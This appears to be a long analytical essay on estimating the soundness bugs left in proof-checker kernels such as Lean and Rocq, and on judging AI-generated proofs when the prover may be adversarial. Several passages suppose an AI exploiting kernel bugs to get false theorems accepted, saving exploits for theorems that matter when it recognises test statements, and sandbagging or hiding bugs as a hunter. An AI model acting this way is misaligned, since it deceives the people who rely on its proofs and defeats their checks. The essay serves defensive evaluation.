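Nothing happened to Rocq's code that week to make it 850 times worse. What changed was the amount and kind of searching. The number of bugs that people find in a year depends on

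```
bugs present  ×  hours of searching in the year  ×  chance of finding each bug per hour
```

and the calendar rate mixes all three together. One a year could describe a very sound kernel under constant attack or a poor one that nobody examines.

For example, suppose that before 2026 people spent 100 hours a year on serious attempts to prove False in Rocq. This figure is invented, because nobody recorded the real one. At one bug a year, people would have found one bug per 100 hours, compared with one per 10 hours for the agents. A factor of 10 in the 850-fold increase would then have come from searching better, and the remaining factor of 85 from spending more hours searching. If people actually spent 10 hours a year, the agents found bugs no faster per hour than people did.

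Paulson's figure of one bug a decade for Isabelle has the same gap, since it comes from the old kind of searching. The rate may stay low when AI agents search Isabelle for bugs, but the record so far can't show this.

Hours are an imperfect measure of search effort because searchers differ in skill, so a total such as "500 hours" should be broken down by who or what did the searching. Clean results also go out of date as searchers improve. If last year's model found no bugs, that is only weak evidence that this year's model will find none.

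### Easy bugs hide the hard ones

The Goel–Okumoto curve and the basic form of capture–recapture both treat all bugs as equally easy to find, but some are much harder to find than others. Fuzzing might find a missing bounds check in minutes, while Lean's hash-collision exploits needed carefully engineered constants.

Here is an invented kernel with 40 bugs. Ten of them take 10 hours each to find on average, ten take 100 hours, ten take 1,000 and ten take 10,000. The expected progress of a hunt is:

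| Hours of searching | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 33 |
| 100 | 17 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 4 |

In the first 50 hours the hunters find about 14 bugs, and in the next 50 only about 3. There are 23 bugs left, but fitting the Goel–Okumoto curve to those two counts gives a total of 18, with one left. The curve gives the right number of easy bugs but can't reveal the others.

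Capture–recapture also underestimates the total when some bugs are much harder to find than others. Another invented kernel has 10 easy bugs that each of two hunters has a 60% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones that each has a 2.5% chance of finding. On average, each hunter finds 7 bugs, with between 3 and 4 in common, which gives an estimate of about 14 bugs when there are actually 50.

In the table, each tenfold increase in effort finds about ten more bugs. Böhme and Falk report much the same pattern for real programs in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), where finding new bugs at a steady rate takes exponentially more computing. A defender who runs two searches of similar size can therefore expect the second to find few new bugs, but an opponent who puts in a hundred times as much effort would find about twenty more.

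### New code and fixes that remove whole families

All these estimates describe one version of a program, and kernels change. A single change to Coq on 23 May 2006, which introduced template polymorphism, caused four of the bugs on the critical-bugs list, and finding them all took 13 years. The developers fixed the first in 2011 and the second in 2014. In August 2019 they fixed a more general form of the 2011 bug, and three months later they had to deal with another variant.

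Faults in other additions were found sooner. Version 8.13 introduced four faults connected with arrays or floating-point numbers, and the developers had fixed two of them by version 8.13.2. The two Rocq faults that VulnCheck credits to Stérin also differ in age. One affects every version before 9.2.0, while VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before Guard Checker Accepts Non Terminating Fixpoint* dates the other to Coq 8.20. Counting discoveries would give them equal weight, but the older fault is evidence of how well people had searched the old code, and the newer one is evidence of how safely the developers were adding to it.

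One fix can also remove bugs that nobody has found. Lean's kernel used to install the recursors it generates without checking them. According to Lean, it now verifies that each of a recursor's rules produces a result of the declared type. Checking only that the result has *some* type would have missed the bug behind the August exploits, because a function that is missing an argument also has a type. The new check should stop any bug that gives a rule's result the wrong type, whatever the cause.

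The 128 MB limit on numbers works similarly. It keeps the kernel's arithmetic within the range where the large-number library has been used extensively, so bugs that only gigantic numbers trigger no longer matter in the default setup.

Nobody can say how many bugs such changes removed. If a change removes five unknown bugs and nobody finds another for six months, the record looks the same as if nobody had searched. An estimate made before a large change shouldn't be applied to the version after it. The Lean Language Reference lists 12 kernel changes for version 4.33.0 alone, so estimates for Lean go out of date quickly.

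### Littlewood and Strigini on very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much reliability anyone could demonstrate for software on which lives depend. They considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), which regulators have applied to aircraft controls.

If a system has run for t hours without failing, and its assessor had no strong view about its failure rate beforehand, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To be even moderately confident that it will run for a billion hours without failing, the assessor would need to have already watched it do so for roughly a billion hours.

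Littlewood and Strigini also considered growth models like Goel and Okumoto's, redundant designs, good engineering practice and experience with similar products. Each adds some confidence, but they concluded that even the combination falls far short of the most demanding targets. They advised engineers to accept that such reliability could not be validated, and to design systems that don't need it.

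The argument also applies to a kernel if one counts proofs instead of hours. A kernel that has checked ten million proofs correctly has an even chance of checking the next ten million without an error. That is excellent for ordinary mathematics but much less reassuring for a checker that must never accept a false proof.

Later work partly solved this problem by changing what the assessor claims beforehand. A flight controller wears out and meets new conditions, but a small program might contain no faults, in which case it will never fail however long it runs. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo ask the assessor only for the probability P that the program is free of faults, and assume the worst about everything else.

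If the program does have a fault, let it fail on each input with probability q. After n inputs without a failure, the chance that it also survives the next m is

```
P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)
--------------------------
  P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n
```

The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses whichever value makes this chance smallest. The results for a few values of P are:

| Belief beforehand that there is no fault | Chance of surviving another n inputs, at least | Chance of surviving any number of inputs, at least |
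|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99% |

This is a real improvement on an even chance, and it doesn't require a convenient assumption about how failure rates are distributed. But as the top row shows, the worst case gives no assurance if the assessor allows no chance that the program is perfect.

In the last column, the guarantee equals the belief the assessor started with. Testing hasn't raised it, because in the worst case the fault is so rare that the n tests would have missed it. That column applies when an adversary can choose the checker's inputs. So the method avoids an impossible amount of testing, but it requires good grounds, from a source other than testing, to believe that the checker has no bugs.

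In 1996, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield found a worst-case result that allows for bugs of different difficulty. If a program started with N bugs, and those found in T hours of searching have been removed, the expected rate of finding more is at most N/(eT) per hour, where e is about 2.718. A very easy bug has probably been removed by then, and a very hard one adds little to the rate, so the bugs that add most are those that take about T hours to find. For the invented kernel with 40 bugs, the limit after 100 hours is about one discovery every 7 hours, while the true expected rate is about one every 21. The assessor still has to put an upper limit on N, but guessing too high does less harm here than in the Goel–Okumoto model.

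### What a defensible estimate has to state

Given all this, "about five soundness bugs remain in Lean" isn't a claim that anyone could check. A usable estimate would include:

- the checker, its version and setup, and the form in which proofs arrive
- what counts as a bug, and how to tell two bugs from two exploits of the same one
- how many hours of searching lie behind the estimate, by which people or models, and which parts of the code they didn't examine
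- how many bugs more than one searcher found
- the estimator, its assumptions and a range instead of a single number
- the changes to the code since the search
- for a conservative Bayesian claim, the prior belief that the checker has no bugs and the reasons for it

In March 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 with experts' tips found seven proofs of False in Rocq in at most 72 hours of computing. If discoveries came independently at a steady rate, seven is consistent with an expected number from 3 to 14, or one bug every 5 to 26 hours. Version 9.2.0 fixed at least two of the seven bugs but still contained at least two others, which Rocq experts found. Nobody has published how many bugs separate searches of the same version found in common, so the public evidence gives a minimum of two bugs for version 9.2.0 but no maximum.

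## Testing small checkers and checkers proved correct

Strigini and Povyakalo's method needs some reason other than testing to believe that a checker has no faults. The reason can be that the checker is small enough for people to read all of it, or that it has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

HOL Light's kernel is a single file of about 500 lines, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out. It has ten inference rules, two ways to make definitions and three axioms, with no built-in support for lists, trees or recursive functions. When a user defines lists, a program outside the kernel finds suitable objects already in the logic, then derives the constructors and the induction principle as ordinary theorems. If that program has a bug, one of its proofs fails and the user gets an error message.

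Lean's kernel does this work itself, so a bug in the code that generates recursors can produce a false induction principle.

After Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, Paulson argued in Machine Logic that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. He associated this practice with systems that store proof objects, since Isabelle and HOL Light do not need it.

Lean's history supports him. Lean 3, which has no known soundness bugs, translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Carneiro explains that this translation was slow and didn't cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel, and Kumar's bug was in the code that does it.

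The main reply is that a richer kernel allows shorter proofs:

```
example : 123456 * 654321 = 80779853376 := rfl
```

The proof is one word because Lean's kernel does the multiplication. HOL Light has to derive the product through many small kernel calls, but it discards the steps. A system that stores its proofs would have to keep every step, so it has a strong reason to let the kernel compute. Hacker News commenters added that Rocq's users want their proofs to contain programs they can run. Another replied that Isabelle also exports programs, without proof objects.

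Small kernels can handle big calculations, but these can take a lot of computing time. In the HOL Light part of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the numerical inequalities took roughly 5,000 processor hours. Paulson's argument therefore seems stronger for data types than for arithmetic.

A tiny kernel still needs some hunting, because one missing condition is enough to break it. HOL Light has a rule that turns "s = t" into "the function taking x to s equals the function taking x to t". The rule must refuse if an assumption mentions x. Without that check:

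```
x = 1  ⊢  x = 1                  assume it
x = 1  ⊢  (λx. x) = (λx. 1)      the illegal step
x = 1  ⊢  0 = 1                  apply both functions to 0
1 = 1  ⊢  0 = 1                  substitute 1 for x
       ⊢  0 = 1                  since 1 = 1 is true
```

With ten rules, a careful reader can write a test like this for every condition in a few days. The rest of the effort should go into examining the programming language, because an LCF-style kernel relies on the language to protect the type `thm`.

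### Translating inductive types into simpler ones

Breitner (2024), in *kernel extension*, proposed taking nested types out of Lean's kernel again. Suppose a user defines a tree whose node holds a list of trees. Carneiro showed in the same thread how to encode a similar type. Adapted to this tree, the first step replaces "list of trees" with a special-purpose type, so that no type is nested any more:

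```
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : TreeList → Tree
inductive TreeList where
  | nil  : TreeList
  | cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
end
```

The next step merges the two types into one family, with a label that records which type each value belongs to:

```
inductive Kind where
  | tree | treeList

inductive Gen : Kind → Type where
  | node : Gen .treeList → Gen .tree
  | nil  : Gen .treeList
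  | cons : Gen .tree → Gen .treeList → Gen .treeList
```

The original tree type is then just a definition, `Gen .tree`. Breitner's kernel would accept it in place of the built-in type only if the constructors and the recursor had the expected types and the recursor still computed the same way. Carneiro wanted nested types out of the kernel too, but he warned that adding new computation rules afterwards could make the kernel loop. He asked for a precise description and ideally a proof.

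Breitner's later tool lean-inductive-models, which caught both cache exploits of August 2026, uses this kind of translation as an outside check, so the kernel doesn't have to change. If the kernel mishandles a complicated inductive type, the tool's check of the simpler version should fail.

The extra work appears to add little time. In Breitner's arena, an entry called ind-models, apparently this tool, gives the right verdict on every test that has one. It checks Mathlib in 36 minutes using 6.0 GB of memory, while the official kernel takes 34 minutes and uses 9.9 GB. If that entry is this tool, speed is no longer much of a reason to trust the kernel's built-in version.

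The 2024 thread also contains a good prediction. Breitner wrote that if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up, the handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list. Arthur Adjedj agreed, and noted that the kernel never type-checked the recursors it generated. Both thought a check would take little work and could do no harm. The developers added one in August 2026, after the exploit.

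### What the proofs about Candle, MetaRocq and lean4lean cover

Candle is a version of HOL Light that Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022. One of its authors is Ramana Kumar, apparently the same person who later broke Lean's kernel. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and its proof has four parts:

1. Every inference rule of higher-order logic leads from true statements to true statements.
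2. The kernel's functions implement those rules.
3. No other code that a user types in can create or alter a theorem.
4. The compiler preserves all this in the machine code.

Every theorem the running program exports is therefore valid in higher-order logic. Because of the third part, this guarantee holds even if the user's code is hostile. Lean has no comparable guarantee, because a metaprogram running in the kernel's process can tamper with the kernel.

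MetaRocq is a formal description of Rocq's logic, written in Rocq. It includes a type checker, and its developers have proved that the checker accepts all well-typed terms and no others. This makes it useful for differential testing, because if the checker and Rocq's kernel give different results on a term that MetaRocq supports, the bug is probably in the kernel. But Carneiro notes that MetaRocq does not yet support everything in Rocq's standard library.

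MetaRocq also assumes that the guard checker works. Both of the Rocq faults that security advisories credit to Stérin were in the guard checker, so the proof would not have prevented them. MetaRocq's developers did expose a bug in Rocq when they tried to prove that removing unused assumptions never affects whether two terms are equal.

| | Candle | MetaRocq's checker | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
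| Logic it checks | Higher-order logic | Most of Rocq's logic | Lean's logic |
| System used for the proof | HOL4 | Rocq | Lean |
| What the proof covers | The whole interactive prover | The type checker | Most of the type checker |
| Lowest level covered | Machine code | Functions written in Rocq | Functions written in Lean |
| Main assumptions | A large enough universe of sets; an accurate model of the processor | Every computation in the logic ends; the guard checker is right | Several unproved conjectures about Lean's logic |

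### What remains unproved in lean4lean

Lean4lean follows the official kernel's code closely, so Carneiro hopes that a proof about one will also be strong evidence about the other. He has proved specifications for the four functions at the centre of the type checker. In simplified form, they guarantee:

```
if it answers "s equals t",     then Lean's rules prove s ≡ t
if it answers "e has type A",   then Lean's rules prove e : A
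```

Soundness proofs don't guarantee that a proof the checker rejects is invalid. This fits lean4lean's record in the Lean Kernel Arena, where it rejects seven valid proofs but accepts no invalid ones. Five of the seven are performance tests, and lean4lean stops on each of them in under a second, probably because it limits certain functions to 1,000 nested calls.

In the 2026 version of his paper, Carneiro lists what is still missing:

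- everything about inductive types and projections
- the conjecture that each expression has only one type, and related claims
- an experimental method for comparing universe levels
- adding new declarations to the environment

Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use a kernel without adding declarations. The missing parts also closely match the bugs of 2026. Kumar's bug was in nested inductive types, Hulin's was in the check on a new opaque declaration, and two other exploits used projections. A hunter should therefore search these parts of lean4lean as thoroughly as an unverified kernel.

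### The soundness bug that the proof exposed

Work on the proof has already exposed one bug in Lean's kernel. When the kernel simplifies an expression, it often needs to know whether the expression contains any variables. Searching for them every time would be slow, so Lean stores a summary in a few bits beside each expression. Carneiro had to prove that this summary was correct, but he couldn't because a large enough expression overflowed those bits.

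Lean did check for overflow, but the check used a command that prints an error message and then continues with a default value, here 0. That was the worst possible value, because a summary of 0 means there are no variables.

Universe levels had the same problem. Carneiro's exploit wraps a level variable u in 2²⁴ copies of "the maximum of 0 and ...":

```
max 0 (max 0 (max 0 ( ... u ... )))
```

This expression equals u, but Lean no longer detected the variable in it, so it treated the expression as the same whether u was 0 or 1. That makes `Prop` and `Type` equal. Then `Bool` is a proposition, and true = false by proof irrelevance.

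A fuzzer would be very unlikely to build a term nested almost 17 million levels deep. Carneiro found the bug by working backwards from a failed attempt to prove a theorem.

The developers fixed the exploit by making the program crash on overflow. However, lean4lean's proof still assumes that the number stored in the summary always equals the true count. Lean can refute this, because it can prove that the stored number is always below 2²⁰. The counterexamples can't occur in practice, since the program would crash first, but Lean's logic doesn't account for the crash. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so a reader has to trust that Carneiro used this one only where it is harmless.

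### Why a system cannot vouch for itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits all these projects, because a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. One can still prove that a checker follows the rules of its logic, since such a proof does not establish that those rules are consistent.

The limit rules out a proof in Rocq that every computation in Rocq's own logic ends. Suppose there were one. A proof of False would then reduce to a final form, which would have to be built from one of False's constructors. False has none, so no such proof could exist, and Rocq would have proved its own consistency. MetaRocq therefore has to assume that computations end.

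Lean can't use this approach, for another reason. Abel and Coquand found a term that makes computation in a logic like Lean's run forever. It relabels a proof using an equality between two true propositions, much like the Coq example from 2013. The loop in Coq proved False, but in Lean it only wastes time, because the argument for Lean's consistency doesn't need computations to end. Lean4lean avoids the problem by limiting nested calls, so the checker always stops.

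People can prove relative consistency, which means that if some other system is consistent, so is this one. In 2006 Harrison proved in HOL Light that its logic, without the axiom that an infinite set exists, is consistent. To cover the full logic, he had to add a stronger axiom. Candle's proof likewise assumes a suitable universe of sets. Carneiro's 2019 thesis proves Lean's consistency relative to ordinary set theory plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them form a model of set theory. Most set theorists are comfortable with this assumption. Carneiro wrote the proof for Lean 3, and it doesn't directly cover Lean 4's nested types. He plans to formalise the proof.

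An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that its own checker is sound. Lean's acceptance of a proof about lean4lean is therefore good evidence against mistakes in lean4lean's code, but no evidence that Lean's logic is consistent. Candle is in a slightly better position because its soundness proof was checked in HOL4, a different program, although HOL4's logic is nearly the same as Candle's.

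### What to attack in a verified checker

The best evidence about where bugs remain comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, in Coq, that the compiled program behaves like the source. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. About six processor-years of testing found no instance where the version of CompCert then under development generated wrong code.

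Earlier versions of CompCert did have bugs outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Others came from the description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold it. The description had left out the size limit, so the proof was correct only for the processor as described.

In 2017, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in three verified distributed systems. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the code connecting the verified part to the outside world, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

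For a verified proof checker, hunters should spend most of their time on what the correctness proof doesn't check, starting with the specification. If a formal description of Lean's logic contains a wrong rule, a checker proved correct against that description will implement the wrong rule. One test is to try to prove False using only the written rules.

The parser is a good target because it handles whatever the attacker sends. The SAT checker drat-trim misread 010 as 8, and even a correct kernel behind that parser would have checked the wrong formula.

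The statements a proof assistant prints need a separate test. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012) shows that several proof assistants can print a theorem in a form that they read back as a different theorem or can't read back at all. A user could then believe that a false statement has been proved, even though the kernel made no mistake. The test is easy to automate by printing each statement, parsing the result and comparing it with the original.

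The compiler matters most for lean4lean, because its proof covers only Lean source code and would not cover a mismatch like the string fault that Trail of Bits found. Lean4lean also shares its data structure for expressions with the official kernel, so a fault there, like the overflow, can affect both. The array and counter overflows of 2026 showed that the runtime is also a risk. Candle's proof covers the compiled code, but Candle still relies on the operating system for input and output.

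Hardware faults are rare, but an attacker can prepare for one. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes a Java program that fills memory with specially arranged data and waits for a single bit to flip. The researchers caused such errors by heating the memory chips with a lamp. About 70% of the single-bit errors let the program break Java's type system and take over the virtual machine. An LCF-style prover also depends on a type system, so the same attack could forge a theorem. Someone who can submit only an exported proof has much less control over memory, and a second run on another machine would probably expose the error.

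## Judging the evidence when the prover is a capable adversary

In ordinary use, a bug matters in proportion to how often people run into it. Suppose a kernel mishandles one proof in a billion. Someone who checks a million honest proofs has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the bug. An attacker who has read the source code submits the bad proof on purpose, so its rarity gives no protection. The attacker still has to find that proof, but the difficulty of finding it has little to do with how rare it is. For example, Carneiro's overflow needs a universe level wrapped in almost 17 million copies of "max", which no mathematician would write but a short loop can produce.

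Ordinary use may also never expose a bug, however long it goes on. Ramana Kumar's bug was in every version of Lean 4 until July 2026, but people writing ordinary Lean didn't trigger it, because the front end checked the argument that the kernel skipped. Ten more years of honest use probably wouldn't have exposed it either. A clean record is still good evidence for honest users, since their future proofs will resemble their past ones.

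In a forum thread from December 2025, Rute asked Violeta Hernández whether the point was that "in adversarial situations, we can always trick Lean". Hernández agreed, but distinguished proofs that abuse the compiler from proofs of the wrong statement. "Always" goes too far, because nobody can trick a checker that has no exploitable bug. But we can't tell such a checker from one with an undiscovered bug by looking at a record of honest use.

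### What one accepted proof is worth

Suppose that an AI's claims are equally likely to be true or false. If a claim is true, the AI finds an honest proof 10% of the time. If it is false, the AI finds an exploit 1% of the time. For 2,000 claims:

```
1,000 true claims   × 10%  =  100 honest proofs
1,000 false claims  ×  1%  =   10 exploits
false share of accepted claims  =  10 / 110  ≈  9%
```

If honest proofs succeed 90% of the time, the checker accepts 900 true claims and the same 10 false ones, so the false share falls to about 1%. The checker and its bugs are the same in both cases. An accepted proof is therefore the weakest evidence on hard problems, where honest proofs are rare.

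A success rate of 10% is realistic for such problems. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI gave an internal model roughly 4,000 mathematical problems and published 719 manuscripts in October 2026. Press reports grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. The success rate is 9% if each family answers one problem, or 18% if each manuscript does. Some manuscripts lack Lean proofs, so the rate for machine-checked results is lower.

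The result also depends on who picks the claims. If only one claim in ten is true, the same success rates give 10 honest proofs for every 9 exploits, so 47% of the accepted claims are false. An adversary that can choose what to prove can reduce the share of true claims to zero, so people should choose the theorem.

The AI can also use its exploit on true claims that it failed to prove. In the original example, that adds 9 worthless proofs of true claims, so about 16% of the accepted proofs are worthless, although only about 8% of the accepted claims are false. This matters more to a mathematician who wants to learn from the proof than to someone who only needs the claim to be true.

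Repeated attempts can make things much worse:

| Attempts at each claim | False share if every attempt is a fresh chance | False share if the checker has a 10% chance of a findable bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9% |

The middle column assumes that attempts are independent, and that each has a 10% chance of producing an honest proof if the claim is true and a 1% chance of finding an exploit if it is false. With enough attempts, the AI can get almost any claim accepted, so acceptance no longer helps distinguish true claims from false ones.

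Assuming independence is unrealistic for exploits, because a checker either has a bug that the AI can find or it doesn't. The last column assumes a 10% chance that it does, in which case the AI has a 10% chance of finding the exploit each time it attempts a false claim. The false share still averages 9%, but there is a 90% chance that every accepted claim is true and a 10% chance that the AI can eventually get any false claim accepted. Relying on many theorems therefore doesn't spread the risk, since they could all fail together.

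Limiting the number of submissions helps only if the AI can't practise on its own copy of the checker, and the kernels are public.

The 1% exploit rate is the hardest number to estimate. One approach is to mix false statements into the AI's tasks and count how many it gets the checker to accept. If the checker accepts none of 300, the AI's exploit rate on such statements is probably below 1%. But an AI that recognises the test statements could save its exploit for a theorem that matters.

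### De Moura's case for convergence

In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Leo de Moura calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety and writes that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". But he is optimistic, arguing that a kernel of 5,000 lines has finitely many bugs and that several kernels under attack by AI will converge on correctness.

There are good arguments for this. Once somebody publishes an exploit, the developers of every other kernel can test against it. Some fixes also remove bugs that nobody has found, as the new check on generated recursors probably did. And an attacker has to get the same proof past every kernel that a user runs.

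The record since July 2026 is also encouraging. Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in 30 days, and the three ways to prove False listed in the release notes of 14 September were already among those eight. By late November, kernels written in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and Lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena.

But knowing that there are finitely many bugs gives very little assurance. Kang and Kim discuss a similar argument about computers. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could prove it safe by checking them all. Nobody could finish, though, and a list of checked states doesn't prove the machine safe unless the list is known to be complete. The bugs in 5,000 lines of code are also finite, but nobody knows how many there are.

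The argument works best for a kernel that stays the same, but Lean 4.33.0 alone made 12 changes to its kernel. The 5,000 lines also exclude the runtime and the library for large numbers, both of which turned out to have faults that summer.

Kernels can also share mistakes. Lean reports that nanoda and the official kernel both accepted one of the August proofs of False. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for running several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That is often true, but the arena's 97 tests can't rule out further shared mistakes, because they cover only faults that somebody has already thought of.

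Even if the kernels are converging, an attacker only has to find one bug before the defenders do. Suppose five exploitable bugs remain, and the defenders search so much harder that they find any given bug first 90% of the time. The chance that the attacker finds at least one first is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the defenders find any given bug first 99% of the time, the attacker's chance is still 5%.

De Moura is probably right about the direction, and his argument is a good reason to keep attacking kernels. But it doesn't establish how long convergence will take, and someone who has to act on a verdict today needs to know how many bugs are left.

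### A bet about fooling the experts

The September 2026 wager between Max and Thomas depends on whether experts would notice within 48 hours that an AI-generated proof accepted by comparator is flawed.

Max argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He expects the cheating to become subtler as the models improve. His work in security has also made him wary of any claim that a system is safe, because attacks can come from outside the part that people are guarding. Rowhammer, for example, exploits the physics of memory chips to change the bits stored in them.

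Thomas also expects cheating and more soundness bugs, but he is relying on the people who would investigate. Whatever passes comparator is available as an exported file, which can't run code. Lean programmers can load its declarations into a fresh process and examine them in as many ways as they like, and an exploit has to look normal every time to escape notice. The malformed type in Kumar's Collatz "disproof" didn't, because it failed when written back out as source code and caused an error when someone tried to inspect it in the editor. Thomas adds that tampering with Lean takes distinctive commands, which a text search can often find.

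The Collatz case partly supports Thomas. Max says anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. But three days passed before Gopinathan reported the underlying bug, even though Kumar was not trying to deceive anyone for long. A disproof of a famous conjecture also invites suspicion, and a false proof of something everyone already believes might get less scrutiny.

Thomas says length is a bigger problem, because models can produce 100 million lines of code and a small exploit could hide among them. Mint reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis after one day. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an account of the checks, reports that as of 22 November, Lean4lean had accepted all 175,187 modules and other independent checkers had accepted the full export. The official kernel was still rechecking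 that export, and an end-to-end check was also running.

The communities' confidence seems justified, given how many checkers had already agreed. But that confidence came from running checkers and comparing statements, since nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. Thomas's methods would have helped only if somebody had thought to run them on the right declaration or had automated them for the whole file.

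Bets of this kind about being fooled also provide little evidence about proofs that stay private. A company that uses a checker to approve an AI's code, for example, has no forum of volunteers looking for something odd. Thomas has the better case for short proofs that many experts discuss, and Max has the better case for enormous ones.

### What to ask about a hunt

A reviewer relying on someone else's hunt for soundness bugs should first check who did the searching. If the hunters are less capable than the prover, the prover may find bugs they missed. For example, Stérin's agents found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel in March 2026, although the kernel already contained bugs that newer models exposed that summer.

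The company that trained a new frontier model may be the only one able to run a bug hunt that matches the model's ability, and the obvious way to run it is with the model itself. But a model trying to get a false proof accepted has a reason to search badly or leave bugs unreported. Adding human experts and models from other companies reduces this risk, although they may be less capable.

A log of the hunters' effort keeps a reviewer from mistaking a short search for a thorough one, but it does not show how well they searched. The reviewer should also ask how many of the prover's proofs the checker rejected, and on how many theorems, because an acceptance after 10,000 rejections is more suspicious than one on the first attempt.

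Planted bugs measure how well a hunt detects faults. The organiser adds some exploitable bugs to a copy of the kernel and counts how many the hunters find. Suppose the real kernel has a 50% chance of containing one exploitable bug, and the hunters find no real bug:

| Share of such bugs that the hunt would detect | Chance that the bug is there after a clean hunt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
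| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Showing a high detection rate takes many planted bugs. If the hunters find all 20 planted bugs, the organiser can be 95% confident only that the rate is above 86%. Showing a rate above 99% at the same confidence would take about 300 planted bugs, with none missed.

The planted bugs also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. Deleting a check from the kernel imitates Hulin's bug well, but it is a poor imitation of the cache fault that needed engineered hash collisions. An AI that remembers Lean's public source code may spot a deleted check at once. The organiser could rename and rearrange the code first, though that might also make the real bugs harder to find. The score on planted bugs is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well the hunt finds real ones, so a low score is a clear sign that the hunt was inadequate.

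The hunt should cover a frozen version of the checker, and the reviewer should confirm that this is the version that accepted the proof. Otherwise, the evidence may be about code that has since changed. The frozen version should include the runtime and libraries, because the arithmetic that a kernel relies on can change even when the kernel doesn't. If anyone finds a bug, the developers have to fix it, and hunters then need to search the changed code again.

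Restricting the features a proof may use protects against undiscovered bugs. A checker that refused all nested inductive types would have stopped Kumar's exploit before anyone knew about the bug. Restrictions also leave bug hunters with less code to search. Lean's size limit on numbers is a mild restriction of this kind, and a company checking proofs from a suspect AI could go much further. However, some legitimate proofs need the forbidden features, and rewriting them to use simpler ones takes extra work. The remaining features can also have bugs. Carneiro's overflow exploit, for instance, needed little more than a very large universe level.

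Finally, the reviewer should ask whether the checkers that accepted the proof have much code in common. Mint names con-leche and con-ron as the two checkers of the Riemann proof that have formal proofs of soundness. They probably share a design, so they shouldn't count as two fully independent checks. Their soundness proofs are still valuable, as long as the specification they use is right.

Checkers with separate code can still share mistakes if they have the same author. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, agents using Claude Code wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, which accepts two invalid proofs. An AI model that writes several checkers may repeat its mistakes in each, even in different languages. If the same model also writes the proofs, it may be unusually good at finding those mistakes. Using checkers with different authors reduces this risk, but they can still all implement the same wrong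 rule, and checking a proof doesn't establish that the theorem means what its readers think.

### How much certainty each use needs

Whether this evidence is good enough depends on what happens if the checker is wrong. It makes sense to rely on an accepted claim if

```
chance it is false × loss if false  <  chance it is true × gain if true
```

This gives a limit on the chance of a false claim:

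| Loss from a false claim, compared with the gain from a true one | Highest acceptable chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |
| 1 million times as large | 0.0001% |

A mathematical claim is usually near the top of the table because mathematicians can withdraw it. They can keep the exported proof and run it through each new version of every kernel, so a proof that exploits a bug will probably fail once somebody fixes the bug. The loss grows as other people build on the result, which is a reason to wait before doing anything expensive. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, and unwire.hk reports that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two more years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers paying. On 22 November, the institute's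 website still listed the problem as unsolved.

Engineering decisions are harder to undo. Brossard warns that a false proof could undermine certification under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, or ISO 26262, one for cars. A manufacturer can re-check the proof and update the software, but only after someone notices the fault, possibly after an accident. Chip companies use formal tools to approve designs, and mistakes in a finished chip are expensive to correct. Donaldson reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that fuzzing found soundness bugs in major commercial tools of this kind.

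Donaldson is nevertheless "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in formal-methods tools are. That doubt is reasonable when the designers want their chip to work, because the tool's bugs are unlikely to hide the particular mistakes they make. It is much less reasonable when the design comes from an AI that may be trying to exploit those bugs.

There isn't always time to check a proof twice. A program can run inside Linux as soon as the BCF checker accepts its certificate, and Cai and colleagues found that a certificate of just 180 bytes could make the checker fail. Running a slower, independent checker before loading the program would help, but it would also delay every legitimate program.

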